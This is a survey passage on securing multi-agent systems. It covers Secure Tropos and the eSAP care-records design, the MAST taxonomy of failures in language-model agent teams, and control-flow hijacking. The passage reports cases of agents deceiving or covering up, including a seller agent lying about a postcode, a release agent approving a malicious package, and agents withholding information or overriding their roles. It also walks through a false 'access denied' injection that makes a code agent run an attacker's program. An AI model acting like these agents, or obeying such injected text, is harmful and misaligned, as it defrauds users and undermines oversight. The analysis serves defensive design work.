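False statements are the hardest fault to repair, because they can get through even when every part of the communication system works correctly. Suppose the office assistant's mail reader accepts the forged approval in a stranger's invoice as genuine, then signs its summary and sends it over an encrypted channel. The payment agent can confirm that the summary came from the mail reader and that nobody altered it, but the invoice is still unapproved. FIPA's assumption that agents are truthful would not help either, because the mail reader may be accurately reporting what it accepted as genuine.

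*On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this more directly. It proposes adding explicit rules to FIPA-style platforms about which of one another's beliefs agents should accept. The payment agent could accept an invoice number from the mail reader, but accept an approval only if the finance department's agent has signed it. Cryptography would enforce the rule, but the designers would still have to decide which agents to trust on which subjects. With design methods such as Secure Tropos, they would consider this before anyone writes code.

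## Design methods for agent systems and the care-records system built with Secure Tropos

The 1998 catalogue lists mistakes to avoid, while a design method specifies which models of the system to draw, in which order, and how to check them against each other. A model is a diagram or form that describes part of the planned system, such as which agents exchange messages or which data each agent can read. The checks help with security because if the designers start with a rule about who can approve an invoice and the finished design omits it, someone comparing the models can notice before anyone writes code.

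### Gaia, Prometheus and MaSE

Wooldridge and Jennings had advised teams to make do with object-oriented methods until researchers developed methods for agents. A year later they helped to fill the gap themselves. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, presented the method that developers now call Gaia. Its users think of a system as an organisation and begin by listing its roles, which resemble jobs in a company. One agent can hold several roles, and several agents can share one. For each role, the designers fill in a form with three main kinds of entry:

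- **Responsibilities** are what the role must achieve and what it must prevent. A payment role might have to pay every approved invoice and never spend more than its budget.
- **Permissions** are the information that the role can read, change or generate.
- **Protocols** are the role's patterns of interaction with other roles. Each has a named initiator and responder.

The paper's running example is a role that keeps an office coffee pot full. It can read whether the machine is empty and change the recorded stock of coffee. It repeatedly fills the pot, tells the workers, checks the stock and waits until the pot is empty. The stock must never run out.

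Designers revise the roles and protocols in turn until they are consistent. They then draw three more models, which assign roles to agent types, list each type's services, and show which types communicate. A team designing the office assistant this way would have to name the role that can start a payment. It would also see that an agent given both the mail-reading and payment roles would have the permissions of both.

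Gaia's creators intended it for systems like ADEPT and ARCHON, in which fewer than 100 agents work towards a result that is good for the whole system, even if it does not suit every agent. They stated that the method was "not intended for systems that admit the possibility of true conflict". An attacker is in true conflict with the rest of the system. A Gaia form can record that the finance role starts payments, but the analysis has no step for working out what happens if another agent impersonates that role. In *The Gaia Methodology*, Cernuzzi, Juan and colleagues (2004) acknowledged that the original version suited only closed systems and described later extensions meant to overcome this.

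Padgham and Winikoff's *Prometheus* added consistency checks that software can partly automate, such as checking that two agents' descriptions mention each other if their functions interact. *An Overview of the Multiagent Systems Engineering Methodology* (Wood and DeLoach, 2001) describes MaSE, a method in which designers draw each conversation as a pair of state machines, one per agent, that define which messages are valid at each point.

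MaSE also assumes a closed system, in which each connection to the outside is handled by an agent that follows the system's protocols. In the office assistant, the mail reader would be such an agent, so the rest of the design would depend on the agent strangers can reach most easily.

### How Secure Tropos describes a system

Tropos starts earlier than these methods, with the people and organisations that the software will serve. It borrows its basic concepts from i*, Eric Yu's framework for analysing what a system needs to do and why. An actor is a person, organisation or program with goals. A task is a way of doing something, and a resource is a physical object or information. In a dependency, one actor (the depender) relies on another (the dependee) to achieve a goal, carry out a task or supply a resource.

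Designers use these concepts in four phases. In early requirements analysis, they model the organisation as it works without the new software. In late requirements analysis, they add the planned system as another actor and assign it some of the existing jobs. In architectural design, they divide the system into internal actors, and in detailed design, they specify the inputs, outputs and control of each one.

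The original Tropos treated security as a "soft goal", a goal with no clear test for whether the system meets it. Low, Mouratidis and Henderson-Sellers (2010), in *Using a Situational Method Engineering Approach to Identify Reusable Method Fragments*, explain that soft goals failed to capture some security restrictions and that designers had trouble telling security requirements from others. Mouratidis's doctoral thesis, *A security oriented approach in the development of multiagent systems* (2004), extended Tropos to address these problems. Mouratidis and Giorgini (2007), in *Secure Tropos*, presented the extension as a way to consider security throughout development rather than after the design is complete.

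Its central concept is the security constraint, a restriction related to matters such as privacy, integrity or availability. A constraint can rule out some designs, conflict with other requirements or make a goal more precise. "Pay only approved invoices" would be a security constraint on the payment agent. A secure dependency is a dependency with at least one such constraint attached, and the actors have to fulfil the constraint for the dependency to count as satisfied. The method distinguishes three kinds by who introduces the constraint:

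- In a **depender secure dependency**, the actor that relies on the other introduces it. Finance staff who rely on the payment agent could insist that it pay only into bank accounts already on file.
- In a **dependee secure dependency**, the actor that does the work introduces it. The payment agent could insist that anyone requesting a payment supply a signed approval.
- In a **double secure dependency**, both actors introduce constraints.

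Designers can use a dependee secure dependency to record what a potential confused deputy should require from its users. Hardy's compiler required only a file name from a customer. However, a secure dependency is valid only if both actors agree to the constraint, and the depender then expects the dependee to try to satisfy it. This resembles FIPA's assumption that agents are sincere. An attacker will not try to satisfy the constraint, so designers still need a mechanism that enforces it.

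In Secure Tropos, designers work from security constraints to agent capabilities in stages. A secure goal defines what an actor must achieve to satisfy a constraint, but not how. A secure task is a particular way of achieving that goal. During architectural design, the designers give individual agents the capabilities to carry out the secure tasks.

Designers also draw a security reference diagram to help them identify requirements. It shows the security features a system needs and the threats to those features. They then check the diagrams against a set of rules to find errors and inconsistencies (model validation) and compare the proposed solution with the organisation's security policy (design validation). Because every phase uses the same concepts, a designer can trace a protection in the finished design back to the rule that made it necessary.

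### From a nurse's duty to a software agent

The main example in this work is the electronic Single Assessment Process (eSAP), a system for health and social care staff in England who assess the needs of older people. A breach could reveal people's personal details and health records. In *Modelling Secure Systems Using an Agent-Oriented Approach and Security Patterns*, Mouratidis, Weiss and Giorgini (2006) chose eSAP's security constraints from security researcher Ross Anderson's policy for medical information systems.

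Mouratidis and Giorgini (2009), in *Enhancing secure Tropos to effectively deal with security requirements*, follow one of these constraints through the design. Before the system existed, a social worker who needed information about an older person depended on a nurse, who was under the constraint "share information only if consent obtained". In late requirements analysis, the designers gave eSAP the job of supplying the information, and the constraint passed to eSAP with it.

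This step guards against the easily overlooked fault of leaving an unwritten rule out of the design. A nurse may refuse to share a record without the patient's consent even if nobody wrote that rule down, but software that takes over the nurse's job will refuse only if its designers included the rule. When the office assistant's orchestrator delegates a task, it often passes on authority to the sub-agent. In Secure Tropos, delegation also passes on the restrictions attached to the task.

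The designers then worked out how eSAP could meet its constraints. For "keep system data private", they considered blocking access altogether or allowing it from only one central computer. Either would have protected the data but made the system too inconvenient to use. They preferred a secure goal, "ensure system privacy", and broke it down into secure tasks such as checking who is requesting access, what that person can access and where information flows. Some tasks could be done in more than one way, such as checking identity with a password, a digital signature or biometrics.

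During architectural design, the designers divided eSAP into internal actors, including an Older Person Broker and a Consent Manager to handle the social worker's request for information and the consent constraint. To see why the Consent Manager exists, a programmer can trace it through the diagrams to a duty that once belonged to the nurse.

The constraint's wording still leaves important decisions open. A program can't ask a patient what an earlier agreement was meant to cover, as a nurse can, so it needs a record of who consented, to the release of which information, to whom and for how long. The designers also need to decide who can create that record. If social workers could enter consent on an older person's behalf, an attacker with a social worker's password could record the consent and then read the file, even though the Consent Manager had followed its rule correctly. A further constraint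 on who can record consent would remove this fault, but someone would have to recognize the need for it.

### Choosing an architecture by its weakest requirement

Mouratidis and Giorgini also had to choose an overall architecture for eSAP. In a client/server architecture, users' computers send requests to a central server. In a mobile-agent architecture, programs move between computers to do their work. The researchers compared the two architectures against nine detailed security requirements. For each requirement, they gave each architecture a weight between 0 and 1, defined as the probability that it would satisfy the requirement. They set the weights after reviewing published studies and comparisons.

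| Main requirement | Detailed requirement | Client/server | Mobile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Collect auditing data | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Integrity | Check data integrity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Privacy | Check data for consent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Privacy | Check access control | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | Check authentication | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | Check information flow | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | Check cryptography | 0.8 | 0.6 |
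| Availability | Back-up procedures | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Availability | Recoverability | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The score for each main requirement is the lowest weight among its detailed requirements, and the score for security is the lowest of the three main scores. In the order integrity, privacy and availability, the results are:

- client/server: min(0.8, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.6
- mobile agents: min(0.6, 0.4, 0.8) = 0.4

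Mouratidis and Giorgini concluded that client/server had a 60% probability of satisfying the security requirements and mobile agents 40%, so they preferred client/server.

Taking the minimum makes sense as a way of ranking designs by their weakest point, because an attacker may need only one. But the minimum is not the probability that a design satisfies every requirement. Three things cannot all happen more often than the least likely of them happens, so 0.6 and 0.4 are only upper bounds. If integrity, privacy and availability were independent, the probability of achieving all three would be their product:

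- client/server: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384
- mobile agents: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.192

The chance that nothing fails also has a lower bound. With client/server, the chances of failing on integrity, privacy and availability are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8, so the chance that nothing fails is at least 0.2. With mobile agents, the chances of failure add up to more than 1, so the lower bound is 0. The chance that nothing fails is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6 for client/server, and between 0 and 0.4 for mobile agents. Since these ranges overlap, the scores alone do not prove that client/server is more likely to satisfy all the requirements.

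The same problem affects the main scores, because each is also a minimum. If all nine detailed requirements were independent, the probability of satisfying every one would be about 7.5% for client/server and 2.5% for mobile agents. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a careful team would probably do well on several of them, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could defeat several at once. Such links tend to make the true probability higher than these figures, but the weights don't show how much higher.

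The choice also depends heavily on one judgement, the weight given to mobile agents for information flow. Mobile agents score 0.4 only because of that weight. If the designers had set it at 0.6, both architectures would have scored 0.6. A low weight is reasonable, since a mobile agent can carry data to computers that the care service does not control, but published comparisons could hardly establish that it should be 0.4 rather than 0.6. The table is more useful than the final percentages because colleagues can see from it which weight to argue about. It also shows that the designers accepted weaker back-up and recovery in exchange for better privacy.

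### Security patterns for developers who are not specialists

Even with an architecture and a list of secure tasks, a developer may not know which agents a secure system needs. Mouratidis and colleagues therefore added four security patterns to Secure Tropos. Each pattern is a reusable solution to a common security problem, with known benefits and drawbacks. The four patterns protect an "agency", a group of agents that share a security policy. Developers of today's agents have similar patterns against prompt injection.

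| Pattern | What it does | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agency Guard | Sends all outside requests through a single entrance | Slower responses, and a single point of failure |
| Agent Authenticator | Checks a digital signature from the agent's owner or from a trusted agency | A single point of failure |
| Sandbox | Runs an unverified agent in isolation and can shut it down | Extra complexity and possibly wasted computing power |
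| Access Controller | Checks each request for a resource against the security policy | A single point of attack |

Suppose an older person uses eSAP to ask for an updated care plan. The guard receives the request, the authenticator checks who sent it, and the access controller checks that the person is entitled to see the plan. The request reaches the Care Plan Manager, the agent that holds the plan, only after these checks. Because each check is done in one place, developers have less code to test, but one error can expose the whole system.

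The designers left the Sandbox out of eSAP because they regarded the older person as a trusted user, but a trusted user's computer may have a virus. The developers of the teaching system EUME made the safer assumption that they could not trust any agent on a user's device. Mouratidis and colleagues also argue for the patterns on the grounds that if the authenticator fails, the Sandbox will still restrict any agent that gets in. Leaving out the Sandbox undermines this argument, because an impostor who got past eSAP's authenticator would face only the access controller, which might apply the permissions of the person being impersonated.

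The three researchers also expressed the authentication patterns in formal logic to check whether solving one problem created another. The Agency Guard prevents agents from choosing the least protected of several entrances. When they formalised this solution, they noticed a hidden assumption that an agent always makes requests on its owner's behalf. An impostor violates that assumption, so the Agency Guard needs the Agent Authenticator as well. They considered the problem solved once agents had to carry a signature made with their owner's private key, and they listed no new problems.

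This falls short of proving that the patterns are complete. As printed, the formula for impersonation describes a request from an agent whose owner is not its owner, which is impossible. It would need separate entries for an agent's claimed owner and its real owner. The empty list of new problems is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that the authenticator is a single point of failure. The exercise was still worthwhile because it led the researchers to state an assumption they had not noticed in the diagrams.

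The same assumption fails in the office assistant if the mail reader obeys a stranger's email, and a valid signature cannot reveal that.

### Attacking the design on paper

Secure Tropos also has designers test the design against imagined attacks. In a security attack scenario, they draw the attacker as another actor, with its own goals and tasks. They mark which resources the attacker would target and which of the system's capabilities would help prevent each attack. They then inspect the scenario for errors, derive test cases from it and add capabilities where the system lacks protection.

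Mouratidis and Giorgini give the example of an attacker who wants to damage eSAP's integrity while a social worker tries to get an assessment. The attacker could alter messages on the network, change values in data files or use a virus to change how programs behave. Their paper presents two test cases in detail.

One attack the researchers considered against the care-records system was password sniffing. The social worker's login details were encrypted, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could decrypt them from a compromised computer on the network, and they concluded that the design did not protect adequately against this. They proposed a list of single-use passwords, so that a stolen password would be useless once the social worker had logged in with it. They gave the users' agents the capability to supply these passwords and the authenticator the capability to process them. This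 protects better against password theft than against a compromised computer, because an attacker in full control of the social worker's own computer might still be able to act after a successful login.

The other test case is a virus. The design could record events, which would help staff detect an infection, but it had no other protection. The researchers added an agent called the Viruses Monitor to watch the system and respond.

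Both tests took place on paper. The developer decides whether the system can prevent an attack, guided only by a rough rule that at least one of the system's capabilities must help against the attack. This standard is low because a capability can help without being enough. In the password case, encryption helped against eavesdroppers, but the researchers rightly judged it insufficient.

Even so, the tests revealed two gaps while they were still easy to repair. The result also shows why designers should not rely on patterns alone. Earlier in the paper, Mouratidis and Giorgini wrote that using the patterns "guarantees the validity of the solution", but the password test then revealed a fault in it.

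### Evidence that the methods make systems safer

The case for Secure Tropos in these papers rests mainly on eSAP. According to Mouratidis, this real case originally motivated the research, and the thesis then used it to demonstrate the method. eSAP shows that the method's creators could apply it to a realistic problem from the first requirements to a detailed design. It is much weaker evidence that another team using it would produce a system with fewer vulnerabilities. The 2009 paper does not compare eSAP with a version designed another way, and its test cases do not involve attacks on a running system. A team with an ordinary security checklist might also have noticed the lack of protection against viruses.

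The evaluation of the patterns was also qualitative. Mouratidis and colleagues compared them with a published set of principles for secure design, such as least privilege and having several layers of defence. They cited an estimate by the people who wrote the principles that following them covers about 90% of potential problems. That estimate is for the principles in general and does not measure how many problems the four patterns prevent. The researchers acknowledged that no approach could guarantee complete security.

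Later papers, which Mouratidis co-wrote, identified limitations in the method. Low and colleagues found that it had no specific technique for deciding when to stop looking for security constraints, so developers and the people they consult have to be satisfied that they have found all the appropriate ones. This is a serious limitation because everything later in the method follows from the constraints. If nobody had thought of consent, the diagrams could still have been consistent, but eSAP would have had no Consent Manager. The method also listed some security tasks without defining techniques for carrying them out.

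Matulevičius, Mouratidis and colleagues (2012), in *Syntactic and Semantic Extensions to Secure Tropos to Support Security Risk Management*, found that Secure Tropos had no concept of risk or risk treatment. Designers could draw a threat, but they could not weigh it against the harm it might cause or record a decision to reduce, avoid or accept the risk, or to transfer it to an insurer. The diagrams could also be confusing because the symbol for a plan could represent something valuable to the organisation, a part of the computer system, a threat or a security requirement. The researchers suggested adding labels, using distinct symbols or splitting the model into separate diagrams.

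Early accounts suggest that few developers outside research used agent design methods. Wood noted in *Multiagent Systems Engineering*, a thesis on MaSE, that multi-agent systems had no standard or widely used design method. Weiß added that the field had not yet agreed on criteria for evaluating such methods. Padgham and Winikoff, presenting Prometheus, observed that many competing methods had been used only by their creators, often on small examples that were never built.

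Prometheus had a stronger record. Padgham and Winikoff developed it with a software company, and both industry practitioners and undergraduates had used it. One second-year student, given deliberately limited help, used it to design and build a system for a simulated manufacturing cell. *Evaluating the Prometheus methodology through a case study* (2007) tested it on an industrial-strength system for handling materials and judged it very suitable. These are good signs that people other than its creators could follow the method, but they are evidence that it helps developers build working systems, not secure ones.

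### Using the methods for language-model agents

All these methods predate language-model agents, but parts of them do not depend on how an agent makes decisions. Padgham and Winikoff considered the early stages of Prometheus appropriate for any multi-agent system, but its detailed design phase is for agents that choose among plans written by their developers. A language model generates its plan while the system is running, so designers cannot check every plan in advance for steps that break a rule.

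The early phases of Secure Tropos would suit the office assistant well. Suppose that, before the company bought the assistant, a finance clerk paid suppliers under the constraint "pay only if a manager has approved". When the assistant takes over the clerk's job, it should take over the constraint too. The designers then have to choose which component will satisfy the constraint.

The designers could assign the constraint to the mail reader by instructing its model to report only approved invoices. The diagram would then show an agent responsible for the constraint, and the design might pass validation, but a stranger's email could cause the model to report a false approval. Alternatively, the designers could add an approval manager, similar to eSAP's Consent Manager, that checks the company's records for the manager's signed approval. This component could be ordinary code because, as Mouratidis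 and colleagues point out, designers can model a system as agents without building it from agents. A false claim in an email would then not affect the approval manager's decision.

The attack scenarios would need a stricter standard for the same reason. An instruction in a model's prompt may well help prevent an attack, so a developer following the 2009 guidance could count it as a capability and mark the attack as preventable. For a language-model agent, designers should also ask whether the protection would still work if the model did what the attacker wanted. The approval manager would still work in that case, unlike the instruction to the mail reader.

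MaSE's state machines could also be useful if ordinary software enforced them. They would limit which kinds of message the mail reader can send and when it can send each one. The software could then block a request to change a supplier's bank details in the middle of a conversation about paying an invoice. But a language model could still misread an invoice, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

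## Failures without an attacker in systems of language-model agents

Language-model agents often fail when nobody is attacking them. Because they leave written records of their messages and actions, researchers can count mistakes that Wooldridge and Jennings could describe only from experience. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such records to build MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They argued that many failures come from the design of the systems and not only from the language models.

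### How the researchers built MAST

The researchers collected traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote to each other and did with their tools. Experts read 150 traces closely, without predefined categories, and grouped the problems they found. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their labels mostly matched.

They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

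κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator finds a certain failure in 10% of traces. They would agree on 82% of traces by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0. They would have to agree on about 98% to reach the MAST researchers' figure of 0.88. That is high, but these annotators had worked out the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less.

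OpenAI's language model o1 then labelled traces from seven agent frameworks. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77. The paper reports 1,642 traces, but Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the data, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, lists 1,242.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
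| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
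| Task verification (23.5%) | Ending early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version called the first group "specification issues" and put the three groups at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those earlier figures.

A failure can be common without being harmful. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to agents that investigate computer outages. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. An agent may have good reason to check the same measurement repeatedly while waiting to see whether a service has recovered.

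### What the failures look like

Several of the less common modes matter most for security, because they affect who makes decisions and what those decisions rest on.

An agent can disobey its assigned role. In some traces of ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer set the product's direction and made final decisions, although both jobs belonged to the chief executive agent. ChatDev described the hierarchy in the agents' instructions, but nothing outside the models enforced it.

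**Withholding information.** In a trace from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent learned from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number. It used the email address anyway, without telling the supervisor, and failed to log in.

Agents should sometimes withhold information. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations. In one run, a supplier's agent revealed confidential findings about an outage while negotiating compensation with a customer's agent. The two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, so a success rate alone would not have shown the leak.

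**Ignoring another agent's input.** In another of their runs, a coordinator asked a legal agent about a discount and received an approval with conditions, including a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the approval to the agent that kept the customer records. In a more dangerous run, a software release might have contained a malicious package. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, but the release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, approved it anyway. It could do this because no mechanism made the release depend on the security agent's decision.

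**Ending early.** A lead agent preparing a legal memorandum asked two specialist agents for help and filed the document after only one had answered. The other, which had the expert report, finished too late, but the memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1.

**Missing or wrong verification.** ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess. Agents can also fail to check each other's statements. In a run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the only agent with web access had two requests refused by its browsing tool, then told a second agent that it had no web access. The second agent accepted this, and the team failed a task that the first agent could have completed with a simple command.

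### The repair experiments

To test whether better design would help, the MAST researchers changed two systems while keeping the language model the same. They first rewrote ChatDev's role instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion. In a separate experiment, they replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of steps with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, or when the loop reached a fixed limit.

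The second system was a team of agents, built with AG2, that solved school mathematics problems. AG2 is a framework descended from Microsoft's AutoGen. One change added a verification section to the instructions, and the other divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| System and test | Model | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | GPT-4o | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
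| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | GPT-4o | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2, mathematics | GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2, mathematics | GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The largest gain on the 32 programming tasks was 15.6 percentage points, but the redesigned ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. Changing the system's structure did not always work better than changing its instructions. With GPT-4, the extra mathematics agents added less than one point, too little to distinguish from the variation between runs.

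The ChatDev gains also amount to very few tasks. The original system solved 8 of the 32, and the two repaired versions solved 11 and 13. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, because the same system can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how consistently agent systems fail or succeed when they repeat a task. They ran 200 web tasks in each of three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected 536 failures. When they simply reran the failed tasks, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and more than half of those 162 attempts failed.

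A correct answer on a rerun doesn't prove that a fault has been fixed. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records, but on a rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the automatic grader accepted it.

Luan and colleagues therefore replayed each failed run exactly as recorded up to a suspicious step, gave the agent an instruction aimed at the suspected fault, and let the run continue. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in one attempt, while up to three plain reruns repaired 6.90%. Nobody has tested the ChatDev repairs this way. The mathematics results are more reliable because the MAST researchers repeated those experiments six times on 200 problems.

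### Is the design at fault, or the model?

The repairs support the claim that design matters, since they didn't change the model. A comparison of two frameworks that imitate software companies also supports it. With the same model on the same kind of programming task, MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but more verification failures.

The evidence that clearer roles reduce failures is weaker. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed, and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting them look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions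 that required combining several facts. Access to evidence is also a design choice, so the study supports the broader claim that design affects how often these systems fail, but it casts doubt on clearer roles as a repair. However, agents in a debate all do much the same job, and roles may matter more in systems such as ChatDev, where agents divide the work.

The choice of model also affects how agents fail. When Sebin and colleagues changed the model but kept the same type of agent, failed runs contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-K2 tended to stop too soon or continue when it should have stopped. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. A designer could add an agent to remind the others what has happened, but this might be unnecessary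 with a better model.

Sebin and colleagues nevertheless recommend structural repairs, reporting gains of up to 53% from them and only about 15.6% from rewriting instructions. This comparison is unreliable because 15.6 is the percentage-point gain from ChatDev's new structure, which is a relative improvement of 62%. They have better support for their more specific advice that ordinary code should decide when a run is finished, using evidence such as a cleared alert. Incorrect verification was much more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones.

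### What newer models still get wrong

The MAST researchers tested models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all of which are now old. Shekkizhar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6. In more than 2,500 runs, they saw agents sometimes repeat a calculation but found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

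Agents did perform checks when the procedure required them. In one run, a release agent had to compare a trained model's outputs with reference values before approving it. The first version failed, and the agent approved a later one only after the difference had fallen to zero. This is some of the best evidence that design matters, because capable models performed the required check but skipped checks left to their discretion. It does not give a failure rate for ordinary products, because the researchers built the scenarios to expose failures and other models labelled many of the traces.

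MAST also misses some failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates a separate list of failures for each system from that system's traces. Lists for six subject areas shared only 14% of their entries on average. A general list would not include, for example, choosing the wrong algorithm for a programming contest.

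A tailored list may not help much more than MAST in practice. When a coding agent reviewed its own work as it went along, it solved 60% of tasks with free-form criticism, 68% with MAST and 70% with a tailored list. Self-review helps against the agent's own mistakes, but an attacker's text that has misled the model may also mislead its review.

### When a failure becomes a vulnerability

An accidental failure becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger it and gain from it. The name of the failure mode doesn't show whether an attacker can do so. For example, *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring agents, links an agent's drift from its task both to deliberate attacks, such as prompt injection, and to hallucination, in which a model makes something up without any attacker.

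Missing verification can meet both conditions. In one scenario by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a marketplace's agent had to decide what to do with a buyer's $428. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent, which had instructions to hide the problem, replied that the delivery postcode matched the order. The seller's own record showed a different postcode, but the marketplace's agent accepted the claim and held the money instead of refunding it.

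Any seller could trigger this failure with one false sentence. The gain was limited, because the seller blocked the refund but did not receive the money. The marketplace could remove the fault by having ordinary code get the postcode from the delivery company, so that the seller's statement would not affect the decision.

The phone agent's failure to share the username in the AppWorld trace was not a vulnerability, because no outsider caused it and nobody gained from the failed login. But the same failure mode, withholding information, could be a vulnerability in the office assistant. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a new bank account number, and the file agent detects the change but leaves it out of its report. The payment agent then pays the fraudster.

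The fraudster could try to trigger the omission with a hidden instruction in the invoice, or send invoices until the file agent omitted the change. Withholding accounted for under 1% of the failures in MAST, but those failures came from ordinary tasks, and an attacker can choose the inputs and keep trying. The designers could remove this weakness by having the payment agent's code compare every account number with the one on file, whether or not another agent has reported a change.

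## AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT: error reports that redirect the whole system

AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT are open-source frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. An orchestrator often picks the next agent by reading the previous agent's report. If a file agent reports that it could not open a document, a helpful orchestrator looks for another way to open it. This makes the team more reliable, but the report may repeat text from the document. An attacker can therefore write a document containing a false error message and a "solution" that calls in a more powerful agent. The dishonest seller in Shekkizhar and colleagues' marketplace used a false sentence to influence one decision, whereas a false error message can influence which agents run, making it a means of control-flow hijacking.

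### How a document can pass for a status report

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between data and metadata. Data is the material a task is about, such as text a user wants summarised. Metadata is information about how the task is going, such as an error message or a status report, which the orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. An ordinary prompt injection puts a command in the data, whereas a control-flow hijack puts text there that looks like metadata, so that the agent reading it passes it on as a report.

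When agents write to each other in free text, nothing marks whether a sentence is an agent's own observation or text it is passing on. For example, "The file could not be opened" might be the file agent's own observation or the first line of the file.

Triedman and colleagues model a system as a graph in which each point is an agent and each arrow shows that one agent can communicate with another. They also use an action trace, the ordered record of what the agents did during one run. The designers decide which arrows exist, but in many systems the orchestrator chooses which to follow during the run. A hijacker can therefore succeed by steering the run along arrows that the designers drew for other purposes, without adding any.

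Their central example is a false "access denied" message. Suppose a team has a file agent that reads documents and a code agent that runs programs, and a user asks for a summary of a document from outside the company. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator asks the file agent to open the document.
2. The document contains text that looks like an error message. It states that access is denied and that running a certain program will restore it.
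3. The file agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its attempt.
4. The orchestrator, still trying to produce the summary, asks the code agent to run the program.
5. The code agent runs it, with whatever access to the computer the designers gave it.

In a normal run, the trace goes from the orchestrator to the file agent, back to the orchestrator and then to the user. The hijacked run adds a visit to the code agent, although every message still travels along a permitted path. The file agent runs nothing dangerous and accurately relays what it read. The code agent receives its request from the orchestrator, which it is supposed to obey, and becomes a confused deputy. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, concludes that each step of such an attack can look valid on its own. The violation becomes clear only when someone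 traces where the request came from and whose authority it carries.

### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, running ten trials of each combination of five orchestrators and four language models from 2024. They reported average success rates of 45% to 64% for the orchestrators, but four of the five averages do not match the means of the results for individual models, so the individual results are a safer guide. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time.

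Ten trials give only a rough estimate for any single combination. Six successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate between about 31% and 83%. The experiments show that the attack works across frameworks, but they are too small to rank similar combinations by safety.

Older prompt injections almost never succeeded when the researchers tried them on the same systems, so a developer who had tested only those would have concluded that the system was safe. An agent's ability to resist commands in a document does little to protect it when it is only reporting an error.

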